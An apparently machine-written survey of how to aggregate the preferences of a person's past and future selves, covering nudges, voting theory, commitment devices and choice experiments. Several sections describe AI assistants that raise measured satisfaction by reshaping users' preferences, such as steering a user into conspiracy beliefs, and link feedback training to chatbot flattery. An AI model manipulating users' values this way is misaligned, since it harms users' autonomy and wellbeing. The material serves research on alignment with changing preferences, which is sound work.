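Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the child she has will face no such risk. She much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will love her child and prefer that child to any other she could have had, so she will be glad she didn't wait.

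She would be just as glad if she waited, because she would love whichever child she had. Her future gladness is therefore no reason to conceive now. The person considering a move abroad has the same difficulty in the version with contented selves, since they will be glad whatever they do. The runner's case is different, because a person who stays on the sofa probably won't be glad of it later.

The same difficulty affects advice from people who have already made the choice. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman argues that a woman can decide rationally whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about it. She considers the objection that parents' testimony is unreliable because they are glad that their children exist. A person making the choice could also ask people who chose not to have children, but if both groups are content, their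 answers will not settle whether to have children.

### Nudges that change values

A *nudge* presents options in a way that makes people more likely to choose one without removing the others, such as listing healthy food first on a cafeteria menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off for it afterwards, given full information and no errors of reasoning. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that this test may not give a unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way.

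A natural repair is to ask people both before and after the nudge. Pettigrew tests this on someone who is deciding whether to adopt a child and values the two lives as follows:

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 120 | 128 |
| Later, as a parent | 8 | 12 |
| Later, without a child | 120 | 128 |

Every possible self prefers parenthood, so a nudge towards adopting passes. But the person would value their life at only 12 as a parent, compared with 120 without a child, when they would feel slight regret. Pettigrew thinks the nudge would be wrong.

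He therefore applies the test to the person's averages, using the weights they give their selves at the time. If the present self has three-quarters of the weight, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 and life without a child is worth 120, so the nudge fails. To pass, it must lead to an option that the person's averages favour both before and after.

This test can also allow nudges that the present self opposes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone values life without a child at 12 and parenthood at 8, but as a parent would value parenthood at 128. With the same weights, parenthood is worth 38, so the government may nudge this person to adopt. The nudge passes the first half of the test as long as the future parent has more than a thirtieth of the weight. A nudge towards moving abroad would fail with these weights, because moving is worth 5 and staying is worth 6.25.

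Many people have never thought about such weights. Pettigrew would let a government nudge them only if it has strong evidence that they would choose weights that favour the nudge. Otherwise, he argues, the government would abuse its power by shaping people's goals in ways they might not choose themselves. The same concern applies to a company whose AI assistant advises someone every day.

### Assistants that create easily pleased selves

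An assistant trained to maximise its user's satisfaction can do well by changing what the user wants. Suppose it reassures the person considering a move so persistently that their later selves, if they stay, will value staying at 9 instead of 7. Although neither country has changed, the average for staying rises from 6.75 to 8.25, and staying now beats moving.

An assistant may be unable to avoid having such influence. Armstrong extends his example with a scheduler who must introduce the person to one of two philosophers. One would persuade them to follow their long-term wish to die at a hundred, and the other their short-term wish to keep living. Whichever philosopher they meet first settles the question for good. The scheduler can't defer to the person's view about which wish should prevail, because the introduction will determine that view.

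Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step t, the world is in a state $s_t$ and the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant takes an action $a_t$, which can affect both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$ for scoring steps, so a designer has to decide whose scores to add up. If each self scores the step at which it exists, the assistant maximises

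$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where H is the number of steps it considers.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He hates the first one and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, influencing Bob gives a higher total from the third step on, when the total reaches −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that if a person would give sufficiently higher average scores after a permanent change than would be possible without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

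They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | each self's, for its own step | rewards creating easily pleased selves |
| Final reward | the last self's, for every step | rewards winning over the last self by any means |
| Initial reward | the first self's, for every step | can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | those of the selves who would have existed without the assistant | gives up on helping people change for the better |
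| Constrained real-time reward | each self's, if preferences develop as they would have without the assistant | often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | the present self's, for the next step only | can reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | those of one self the designer considers correct | someone has to decide which self that is |
| ParetoUD | those of every reachable self, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | often permits only inaction |

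Carroll and colleagues think systems that recommend videos or posts come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare final reward to standard training from human feedback, in which people judge a chatbot's answers after reading them. That similarity could help explain why chatbots flatter people.

Following the initial self's preferences can also go wrong. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, though he would then score every step at −10. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when such an assistant learns his preferences, it will keep him one.

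An assistant can also hold people back unintentionally. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model users whose circumstances keep changing and whose assistants learn their values gradually. At each step, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its estimate of the user's values and the actual values. It also pulls the user towards that outdated estimate with strength α. Without social influence or random variation, and with circumstances changing at a steady rate, their equations imply that the assistant multiplies the user's lag behind those circumstances by 1 + α/λ. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, users fall five times as far behind as they would without an assistant.

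ParetoUD applies the unanimity principle to every self the assistant could bring about. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction. In the decision about moving, what it permits depends on what the person would do if the assistant did nothing. If the person would stay, the selves who like staying block any push to move, and the reverse holds if the person would move.

Unanimity can also permit too much. In Pettigrew's example of the unhappy parent, every possible self prefers parenthood to life without a child. ParetoUD therefore lets an assistant steer someone who would otherwise remain childless into parenthood, even though they will value their life as a parent at 12 and would have valued their childless life at 120.

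### Governing how preferences change

If no choice of self is safe, designers need a way to tell acceptable changes of preference from unacceptable ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on people whose moral judgements shift over time, argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes and may ignore illegitimate ones. This requires developers to know what caused the change. The AI should follow someone's later answers if they come from more careful thought, but arguably not if the person has merely stopped considering all the information.

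Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose making the development of preferences itself the object of alignment. They consider ParetoUD too cautious to be useful, since inaction always satisfies it, and they regard some influence as natural and unavoidable. Their assistant maximises an estimate of the person's wellbeing within five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits lasting conflict between the person's urges, goals, commitments and values.
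- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person, looking back at the end, would have preferred an available alternative.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the assistant changes the person's preferences.
- Epistemic integrity means that the assistant must not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment means that the assistant should keep more options open for the person when it is less sure what they want.

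Reflective endorsement gives the final self the authority to judge the whole process, so an assistant could satisfy it by winning that self over. Bob, for example, will be glad of the conspiracy theories by the end, though epistemic integrity would rule them out if they are false. But an assistant could also talk someone into loving the life they already have by dwelling on its real advantages, without saying anything false. That person might end up with no regrets, inner conflict or new mistaken beliefs. Only the limit on influence would then prevent this, unless the assistant is so unsure of what the person wants that it keeps the move open.

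To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences $\theta_t$ under the assistant's policy π with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B.$$

Here d measures distance and B is the total influence the designer allows. A second limit applies to the distance at each step. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large effects. Suppose preferences are numbers on a scale, and an assistant is equally likely to make someone much more cautious or, by the same amount, more reckless. Its measured influence would be zero.

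The limit also depends on the baseline. For many uses, the baseline could be what would have happened with minimal intervention, but for a teaching assistant, Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor. They acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when someone's preferences are already causing harm, as in addiction. A designer who chooses a different baseline in such cases has already decided which future self the person ought to become.

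## Incentives: when the present self misreports its wishes

The rules so far combine what each self really wants. But an election relies on ballots, and voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their wishes. Suppose the selves at 20, 40 and 60 could all vote on where to live, with the most first-choice votes winning and ties broken alphabetically. If they vote honestly, the city, the coast and the farm get one vote each, and the city wins the tie. The 40-year-old prefers the coast, then the farm, then the city. If that self votes for the farm instead of the coast, the farm wins by two votes to one.

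Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that nearly all voting rules have this weakness, and Mark Satterthwaite published a similar proof in 1975. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for rules that always choose a single winner from three or more options and work for every profile. At least one of these things is true of any such rule:

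- One voter is a dictator, whose first choice always wins.
- Some option can never win.
- In at least one profile, some voter gets a better result by reporting a false ranking.

A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can gain by a false report. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. But when a person is choosing among three places to live, some self could gain by a false report under any rule that keeps all three possible and lets no self dictate. Asking the selves for marks out of ten instead of rankings wouldn't help, because Gibbard proved the result for every procedure that doesn't involve chance.

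Chance helps only a little. A person could draw one self at random and do what that self wants, which gives no self a reason to lie. According to Conitzer and Walsh, when there are at least three options, this is the only strategyproof method that never picks an option when every self prefers the same alternative. But few people would want to leave a decision like where to live to chance.

### Why an assistant brings the problem back

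Pettigrew thinks that tactical voting does not arise within a person, because his theory combines the selves' true rankings, not their reports. He mentions one exception, in which a present self who wants to join the police and ranks librarian second might work up a dislike of books until librarian came last. The changed ranking would be genuine, so it would count. Pettigrew doubts that people can manage their preferences this way, and he doesn't think the possibility is a strong reason to reject the Borda count. Changing one's preferences is also riskier than lying about them, since someone who became a librarian anyway would hate the job.

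An AI assistant can't observe the selves' true rankings, so it has to work from what the user says and does, and only the present self can say or do anything. Earlier selves may have left records, but later ones have left nothing. In an election, other voters can respond to one person's tactical vote by voting tactically too, but a person's sixty-year-old self can't respond when the twenty-year-old self misreports its wishes.

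A user has no reason to lie to an assistant that simply follows orders. The temptation arises when the assistant also gives weight to the user's other selves, for example when it manages a retirement account or chooses which jobs to apply for. The more weight it gives them, the more often it will overrule a present self who reports its wishes honestly.

In Pettigrew's careers example, the first person's present self prefers police officer to librarian, but both possible future selves put librarian first, and the Borda count favours librarian if every self reports honestly. Suppose the present self instead reports librarian as its last choice, which moves the three careers it really ranks below librarian up one place each.

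| | Present self's points, honest | Present self's points, false | Expected score, honest | Expected score, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 5 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Librarian | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Carpenter | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Actor | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Ranger | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

Librarian's score falls to ½ × (1 + 5)/2 + ½ × (1 + 5)/2 = 3, so police officer wins. A smaller lie, swapping only librarian and carpenter, would have been enough, because librarian would then score 4, still below police officer's 4.25. An assistant would find it very hard to tell that report from an honest one.

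Developers train many AI systems by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite earlier work showing that the standard methods implicitly combine people's preferences by Borda count. They prove that, with one existing method for combining diverse preferences, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, that person disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that affects nobody's satisfaction.

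Preventing such lies completely can greatly reduce the selves' total satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that any strategyproof method for k people achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the greatest possible total satisfaction. If we apply this to three selves, such a method can guarantee no more than a third of that total. The worst case is extreme, though, because it allows the selves to have any preferences at all.

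### Savings rates and the median

Suppose instead that the choice is what share of income to save. The present self wants 10%, and two other selves want 20% and 30%. If the assistant takes the mean of their reports, an honest report from the present self gives 20%, but reporting 0% gives (0 + 20 + 30)/3 ≈ 16.7%, which the present self prefers.

If the assistant takes the median, the result stays at 20% whether the present self reports 10% or 0%. The present self can change it only by reporting more than 20%, which moves the result further from what it wants. So the median, which Black showed to be the majority winner for single-peaked preferences, also removes the reason to lie. In this example, the present self gets any rate it asks for between 20% and 30%, and the nearer limit otherwise.

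Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the rules that give no voter a reason to lie, treat voters equally, never choose an option that everyone likes less than another, and ask each voter only for a favourite. Each rule adds some fixed ballots, fewer than the number of voters, and takes the median. If three selves vote to save 10%, 20% and 30%, adding two fixed ballots for 25% raises the median from 20% to 25%. Someone worried about saving too little could therefore raise the saving rate without giving any self a reason to lie. But they would have to choose the fixed ballots in advance, and the present self would presumably make that choice.

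The median needs options on a line, so it is no help with city, coast and farm.

### When one report changes several votes

The median is strategyproof only if the present self's report doesn't change the other votes. An assistant may predict the later selves' wishes partly from what the user says today. Suppose it expects the two later selves to want to save 10 and 20 percentage points more than the present one. If the present self honestly reports 10%, the assistant correctly predicts 20% and 30%. The table shows what happens if the present self reports 0% instead.

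| How the assistant predicts the later favourites | Predictions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From other evidence only | 20% and 30% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Half from other evidence, half from the report | 15% and 25% | 13.3% | 15% |
| From the report only | 10% and 20% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the false report lowers all three votes by ten points. The present self has in effect cast every vote the assistant counts, so it gets exactly what it wants under either rule.

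Fernando could do something similar. With equal weight on his present and retired selves, his averages favoured his children over charity by 6.6 to 6.0. If he says he values charity at 10 instead of 8, charity's average rises to 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.2 and it wins. Most of the increase comes from his present self's share of the weight. The rest comes from the 20% chance that his values won't change, in which case the assistant expects his retired self to share the exaggerated value.

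An assistant could avoid relying on the present self's reports by using other people's lives to predict what later selves will want, but its predictions would be less accurate for anyone unusual. What people say about themselves is often the best evidence of what they will want, so ignoring it would give later selves votes that don't reflect their wishes.

### Evidence from recommendation systems

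All of this is theory, since no published study appears to have tested whether people misreport their wishes to an assistant in order to outvote their later selves. The closest evidence comes from services that recommend music and videos.

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and ran an experiment with 750 people. They told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and varied what they told people about how the system learned their tastes. People who heard that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who heard that it mainly used listening time. People who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignore songs they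 like so that they don't get too many similar ones. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports an earlier online survey, which also found that people choose content partly to influence later recommendations.

So people do adjust what they tell a system when they expect it to learn from them. But these users were trying to improve their own future recommendations, which is nearly the opposite of overruling a later self. For example, a person who skips a song they enjoy misleads the system now to get better recommendations later.

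*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this helpful kind of misreporting. A reflective part of the user decides whether to open a video and an impulsive part decides how long to watch, while the service tries to maximise viewing time. Suppose tempting videos hold the user for 30 minutes on average and useful ones for 10. A user who always opens the useful videos must refuse more than two-thirds of the tempting ones before the service gains more by showing useful ones. Refusing means giving up some enjoyment now, so it is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a small signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look. An assistant that tried to see through every misleading signal could make it harder for users to steer the service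 this way.

### Old answers and repeated questions

An assistant can use answers the person gave before the present decision came up. If someone has told it each year what share of their income they want to save, it could take the median of the last five answers. A false answer of 0% after four answers of 10% would leave the median at 10%.

Taking the median of five yearly answers makes the assistant slow to respond to real changes, because a new wish takes three years to become the median. Blandine would go on hearing about bands for years after losing interest in them. Old answers may also be dishonest. A 20-year-old who knows that the assistant will consult her answers when she is 40 has a reason to exaggerate them.

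Asking the same question several times over a few weeks is quicker. It would catch passing impulses, since the man with his hand on the plaster will give a different answer an hour later, but would miss someone who lies every time. The assistant might get more honest answers by asking before the user knows how the answers will be used, but many users would object to it hiding its reasons for asking.

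### Commitment against flexibility

The assistant could also use the other selves' wishes to draw up a list of permitted options, then give the present self its favorite from the list. The present self has no reason to lie, because its report can't change the list. In the running example, the selves at 40 and 60 together give the city the fewest Borda points, so the assistant might rule it out and let the twenty-year-old choose the coast. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, one of the other selves could gain by lying in some profile, but those selves are not present to lie.

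Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out the best list of spending options for an earlier self to leave to a later one. The later self has present bias, but only it knows how badly it needs money now. If the earlier self fixes all spending in advance, the person can't respond to an unexpected medical bill, but if it fixes nothing, the later self overspends.

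Both selves agree that spending c now and k later brings satisfaction of θU(c) now and W(k) later, where θ measures current need. The earlier self wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), while the later self maximises θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1.

For example, suppose the person has 100 to divide, satisfaction is the natural logarithm of spending in both periods, and θ is 0.8 in an ordinary year and 1.2 in an expensive one, with equal chances. The earlier self would like to spend 44 now in an ordinary year and 55 in an expensive one. It could offer those two amounts and ask which kind of year it is. By falsely claiming an expensive year, the later self would gain 0.8 × ln(54.5/44.4) ≈ 0.16 in present satisfaction and lose about 0.20β from the future. It will therefore tell the truth only if β is at least about 0.82. The best offers for different degrees of present bias are:

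| | Spending now, ordinary year | Spending now, expensive year |
|---|---|---|
| β of 0.82 or more | 44 | 55 |
| β = 0.7 | 49 | 58 |
| β of 0.67 or less | 50 | 50 |

With β = 0.7, the earlier self has to allow more spending in both kinds of year to give the later self a reason to report truthfully. With a stronger bias, the extra spending would outweigh the benefit of flexibility, so the earlier self does better to allow only one amount.

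When need can take any value in a range, Amador and colleagues prove that the best list always includes a minimum level of saving. The later selves who ask to spend the most want more than the earlier self would approve even in the neediest year, so there is no point in distinguishing between them. If need is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 in the example above, the person should have to save at least 42% of the money when β is 0.9, and at least 46% when β is 0.7. Above the minimum, they can choose freely. A minimum alone is enough unless greater needs become rare too quickly, in which case removing some intermediate amounts also helps.

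The best commitment sometimes includes a wasteful penalty, such as a charge for early withdrawal. The charge can discourage false claims of need, but a person in real need may have to pay it too. Amador and colleagues had concluded that the best commitment never includes such a penalty when there are only two levels of need, but *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) shows that it can. As Ambrus and Egorov explain in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (2012), the original analysis had assumed that the person withdraws some money in every period.

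Another option is to check the claim. Halac and Yared show in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* that if checks are cheap enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause. The person can spend up to the limit without giving reasons, or ask for a check and then spend what the need justifies. An assistant could easily check a medical bill, but would find it much harder to check whether someone really dislikes libraries.

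These models take the earlier self's view as the standard, which is reasonable if the selves disagree only because of present bias. It is less reasonable for Fernando, whose retired self will have different values and may not be short-sighted. Limiting that self's choices would prevent it from misreporting, but only by letting his present self decide.

### Other ways to change the result

False reports are one of several ways to influence a vote. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers AI systems that follow the combined values of a society. Baum defines manipulation broadly, as anything that changes those combined values so as to produce a choice the manipulator prefers. It can affect who counts (*standing*), how the system finds out what they value (*measurement*) or how it combines their values (*aggregation*). Each has a counterpart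 within a life:

| | Baum's example | Within a life |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | giving only allies a say | deleting the records of an earlier self who disagreed |
| Measurement | asking loaded questions | giving false reports, or working up a dislike of books |
| Aggregation | drawing electoral districts to favour one side | dividing the life into periods that favour the present ranking |

The present self can often do all of these, because it both sets up the assistant and answers its questions. As we saw, giving one vote to each year instead of each ranking can turn a cycle into a win for the city. A 25-year-old who wants the city can tell the assistant to count years and give a respectable argument for it. Baum warns that designers can do the same, choosing a defensible method because it gives the result they want.

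Baum doesn't think all manipulation is bad. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and most of us approve of it. We therefore need a standard for telling good influences from bad ones, and Baum argues that it can't come from the combined values, since they depend on which influences we allow. The person choosing between the police and the library could spend a week working in a library or a week with friends who make fun of librarians. Either might move librarian to the bottom of their ranking, and an assistant given only the new ranking would treat the two cases alike.

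## Experiments on people who disagree with themselves

Every rule so far depends on knowing how each self ranks the options. To find out, someone has to ask, and people often give different answers when asked the same question twice. They may have changed their minds, but they may also have been careless or found the options nearly equal.

### Three candidates for marriage

Kenneth May tested his idea that criteria act as voters within one person on 62 college students. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe the experiment. The students chose among three hypothetical marriage partners:

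| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Each candidate beats one of the others on two qualities out of three, in the same pattern as city, coast and farm. Seventeen students gave circular answers, all preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. May took this as evidence that they had chosen whichever candidate was better on more qualities. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May 1954), he argued that in many economic situations utility theory can't describe people's preferences even approximately.

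The number of cycles is weak evidence for May's explanation. If all 62 students had tossed a coin for each pair, about a quarter of them, or 15 or 16, would have given circular answers. Their direction is stronger evidence, since the chance that 17 cycles produced by coin tosses would all run the same way is about 1 in 65,000.

However, another explanation also predicts the direction of the cycle. Suppose 14 of the students always chose the more intelligent candidate, while the other 48 judged each pair by a single quality picked at random. We would expect about 21 students to rank the candidates by intelligence, 14 to produce May's cycle and two to produce the opposite one. The actual numbers were 21, 17 and none. So the students may have counted qualities, as May thought, or kept changing which quality they cared about.

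Most of the students avoided cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that people can weigh one quality against another, and are more inclined to do so once they notice that their choices form a cycle. But they also think people are very tempted to count criteria when one option wins on eleven out of twelve. Even a rule that requires a win on eleven of twelve criteria can produce a cycle if there are twelve options.

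Other sensible shortcuts have the same problem. Suppose an employer prefers the applicant with the higher IQ, unless the difference is less than three points, in which case the employer prefers the one with more experience. The employer then prefers an applicant with an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience to a second with 117 and three years, and the second to a third with 119 and none. But the employer also prefers the third to the first, because their IQs differ by four points.

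*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues more generally that some inconsistency in everyday choices is unavoidable for anyone who, like Steedman and Krause's Faust, has no common measure for different values.

### The same choice twenty times

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for circular preferences among five gambles in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. From 18 student volunteers, he picked eight who seemed prone to circular choices and had each choose between every pair of gambles 20 times. He counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By this measure, some of the eight had circular preferences.

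Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that Tversky's measure is a majority vote. They imagine a student, Jim, who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Jim begins to doubt that she is rational, but she always chooses the place closer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the cycle appears only when Jim adds up her choices across days.

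The adviser has, in effect, three selves whose rankings follow the same pattern as those in the running example. If Tversky's students were like her, each of their momentary selves had an ordering, as Arrow's framework requires, and the cycles came from combining those orderings.

Regenwetter and colleagues propose a test that allows for such changes. Suppose a person always has some transitive ranking, but not always the same one. If they choose x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, so they must choose x over z at least that often. In general, writing $P_{xy}$ for the probability of choosing x over y,

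$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1.$$

For up to five options, any set of choice probabilities that meets this condition for every three options could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. The adviser's choices meet the condition, but those of someone who always followed May's majority rule would not, because the left-hand side would be 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

Six of Tversky's eight students broke the limit, but only one did so by more than chance would easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 undergraduates not screened for inconsistency. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets of five, two with cash prizes and one with prizes such as coffees or film rentals. At the end, the students each played one of their chosen gambles for real. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two broke the limits significantly, both from the same student.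 In simulations of an experiment this size, the test detected about 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that break the limits.

Statisticians have also disagreed about Tversky's original measure. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found in 1985 that only one of his violations was significant under the correct test. In 2005 Jay Myung and colleagues used a different method to compare several models, and their results supported Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that this comparison left out models in which a person moves between transitive rankings. Other experimenters have since designed simple lotteries for which cycles can be the most common pattern, even after allowing for choices that vary randomly around transitive preferences.

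Passing the test doesn't show that a person's preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, and otherwise holds one of the six possible rankings of the three options at random. They will choose A over B with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and likewise B over C and C over A. These are the adviser's proportions, so counting choices between pairs can't distinguish the two. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of circular preferences might also fit their data, but they prefer the simpler model.

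A low number of cycles does not prove that a person has fixed preferences either. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, study people who have no fixed preferences and compare options by random sampling. With three options, such people still avoid cycles fairly often.

### Which self is typical?

Even without a majority cycle, it can be unclear which option a person's varying answers favour, because majority voting and the Borda count can disagree. Regenwetter and Popova (2011), in *Consensus with oneself*, noted that people's choices often fluctuate dramatically over very short periods. They treated one person's repeated choices as votes and looked for both cycles and disagreements between the two methods.

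Suppose a person ranks city over coast over farm on three days, and coast over farm over city on two. The city beats each alternative by three days to two, but the coast gets 12 Borda points to the city's 11. An experimenter who reports the person's most frequent choice will say they prefer the city, while an AI assistant that in effect uses the Borda count will recommend the coast.

Majority voting can be just as misleading when experimenters combine answers from different people. Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues (2008), in *Behavioural social choice*, give an example with three gambles and three people. All three follow the same standard theory of risky choice, but with different degrees of caution, and each ranks the gambles transitively. Their majority choices form a cycle that perfectly matches a rival theory none of them follows.

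They also report that surveys and election ballots contain almost no evidence of majority cycles. Many theorists had expected cycles to be common because they assumed that voters were equally likely to hold any ranking, but even tiny departures from that assumption can change the prediction a lot. With three selves and three places, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings produce a cycle, so the assumption implies a cycle about 6% of the time. A person's selves probably agree more often than randomly chosen rankings do, which should make cycles like the one in the running example rarer. But the ballots come from different people voting at the same time, so we can't infer from them how often one person's rankings at 20, 40 and 60 form a cycle.

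### Planners who choose for others

Jackson and Yariv proved that any compromise between people with different discount factors is present-biased if it simply adds up their values. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports how people make such compromises. Each participant acted as a planner whose choice affected the payments of other participants, who differed in their discount factors.

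About three-quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. The rest were either biased towards the future or inconsistent in ways that varied with the situation. A planner could have avoided reversals by always following one member of the group, but hardly anyone did.

Jackson and Yariv estimate that just under a third of the planners cared only about the total payoff. The others also disliked inequality, but most disliked it only slightly and chose a lower total only when the spread of payoffs, measured by the standard deviation, was more than three times the difference in average payoffs.

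We can see how this affects reversals by returning to Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. One planner looks only at their average payoff. Another subtracts a third of the standard deviation from it. They compare 10 units with 15 units a period later:

| Delay before the 10 units | Average from 10 | Average from 15 | After subtraction, 10 | After subtraction, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
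| None | 10 | 9.75 | 10 | 9 |
| One period | 6.5 | 6.68 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Two periods | 4.45 | 4.78 | 3.80 | 3.81 |

The first planner makes the same choices the household made earlier. The second planner will wait for the 15 only when both rewards are two periods further off. Disliking inequality delays the reversal here but does not prevent it.

The experiment supports the idea that present bias can come from a compromise between patient and impatient interests. It doesn't show that this is why individuals are present-biased, because the planners chose for other people. Someone deciding about their own savings is also one of the selves affected, and may not care about inequality between their selves as they do about inequality between strangers.

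Ambuehl and Bernheim, in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, asked people to choose for groups by combining the members' rankings. They found that few followed the majority, while many used rules that favour compromise. In the five-day example, such a rule might choose the coast, which is never ranked last. Participants also treated an option's position in a ranking as evidence of how strongly someone felt about it, much as Pettigrew recommends.

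An experiment on German legislators by Ambuehl and colleagues comes closer to conflicts within a life, because it also covered people whose own preferences conflict. Economists often use a long-run criterion, which justifies intervening only when the appeal of an immediate reward may have distorted a choice. The legislators' decisions did not support that criterion, and the public's views were largely the same. When the conflict was between different people, the legislators cared much more about avoiding anyone's least favourite option than about giving anyone their favourite. Showing that an economist or an AI assistant should adopt these attitudes would take a separate argument, but they make the long-run criterion harder to defend as common sense.

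### Changed answers and changed minds

*Moral Change or Noise?* tries to separate unstable answers from real changes in how people decide. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each patient had eight characteristics, including the number of children who depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add and how much they used to drink. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics reordered each time so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

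Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Changes were more common when the two patients were closely matched by the participant's own standards, and among participants who took more characteristics into account. People who took longer to answer changed their answers somewhat more often, so the changes were not just the result of rushing.

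The study measures *response stability* by how often someone gives their more frequent answer to a repeated choice. To measure *model stability*, it fits a simple statistical model to all of a person's answers in each session, then checks how often the models from two sessions make the same predictions, after allowing for chance agreement. Someone can change their answers without changing their model, for example by wavering between two patients who seem equally deserving. Conversely, a participant who stops caring about past drinking may still give the same six answers if other characteristics settle those choices.

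The two kinds of change are hard to separate. Each model estimates the importance of eight characteristics from only 60 answers, so careless answers in one session can make the person's principles appear to have changed. People with unstable answers also tended to have unstable models (a correlation of 0.65). But carelessness alone would not explain why models from sessions further apart agreed less, an effect that was statistically significant but small (a correlation of −0.12).

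The study then divides people at the median on each measure. This gives 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and 104 who were unstable on only one. These groups can be used to compare how well AI systems predict stable and unstable people, but because the split is at the median, their sizes don't show what share of people are unstable in any absolute sense.

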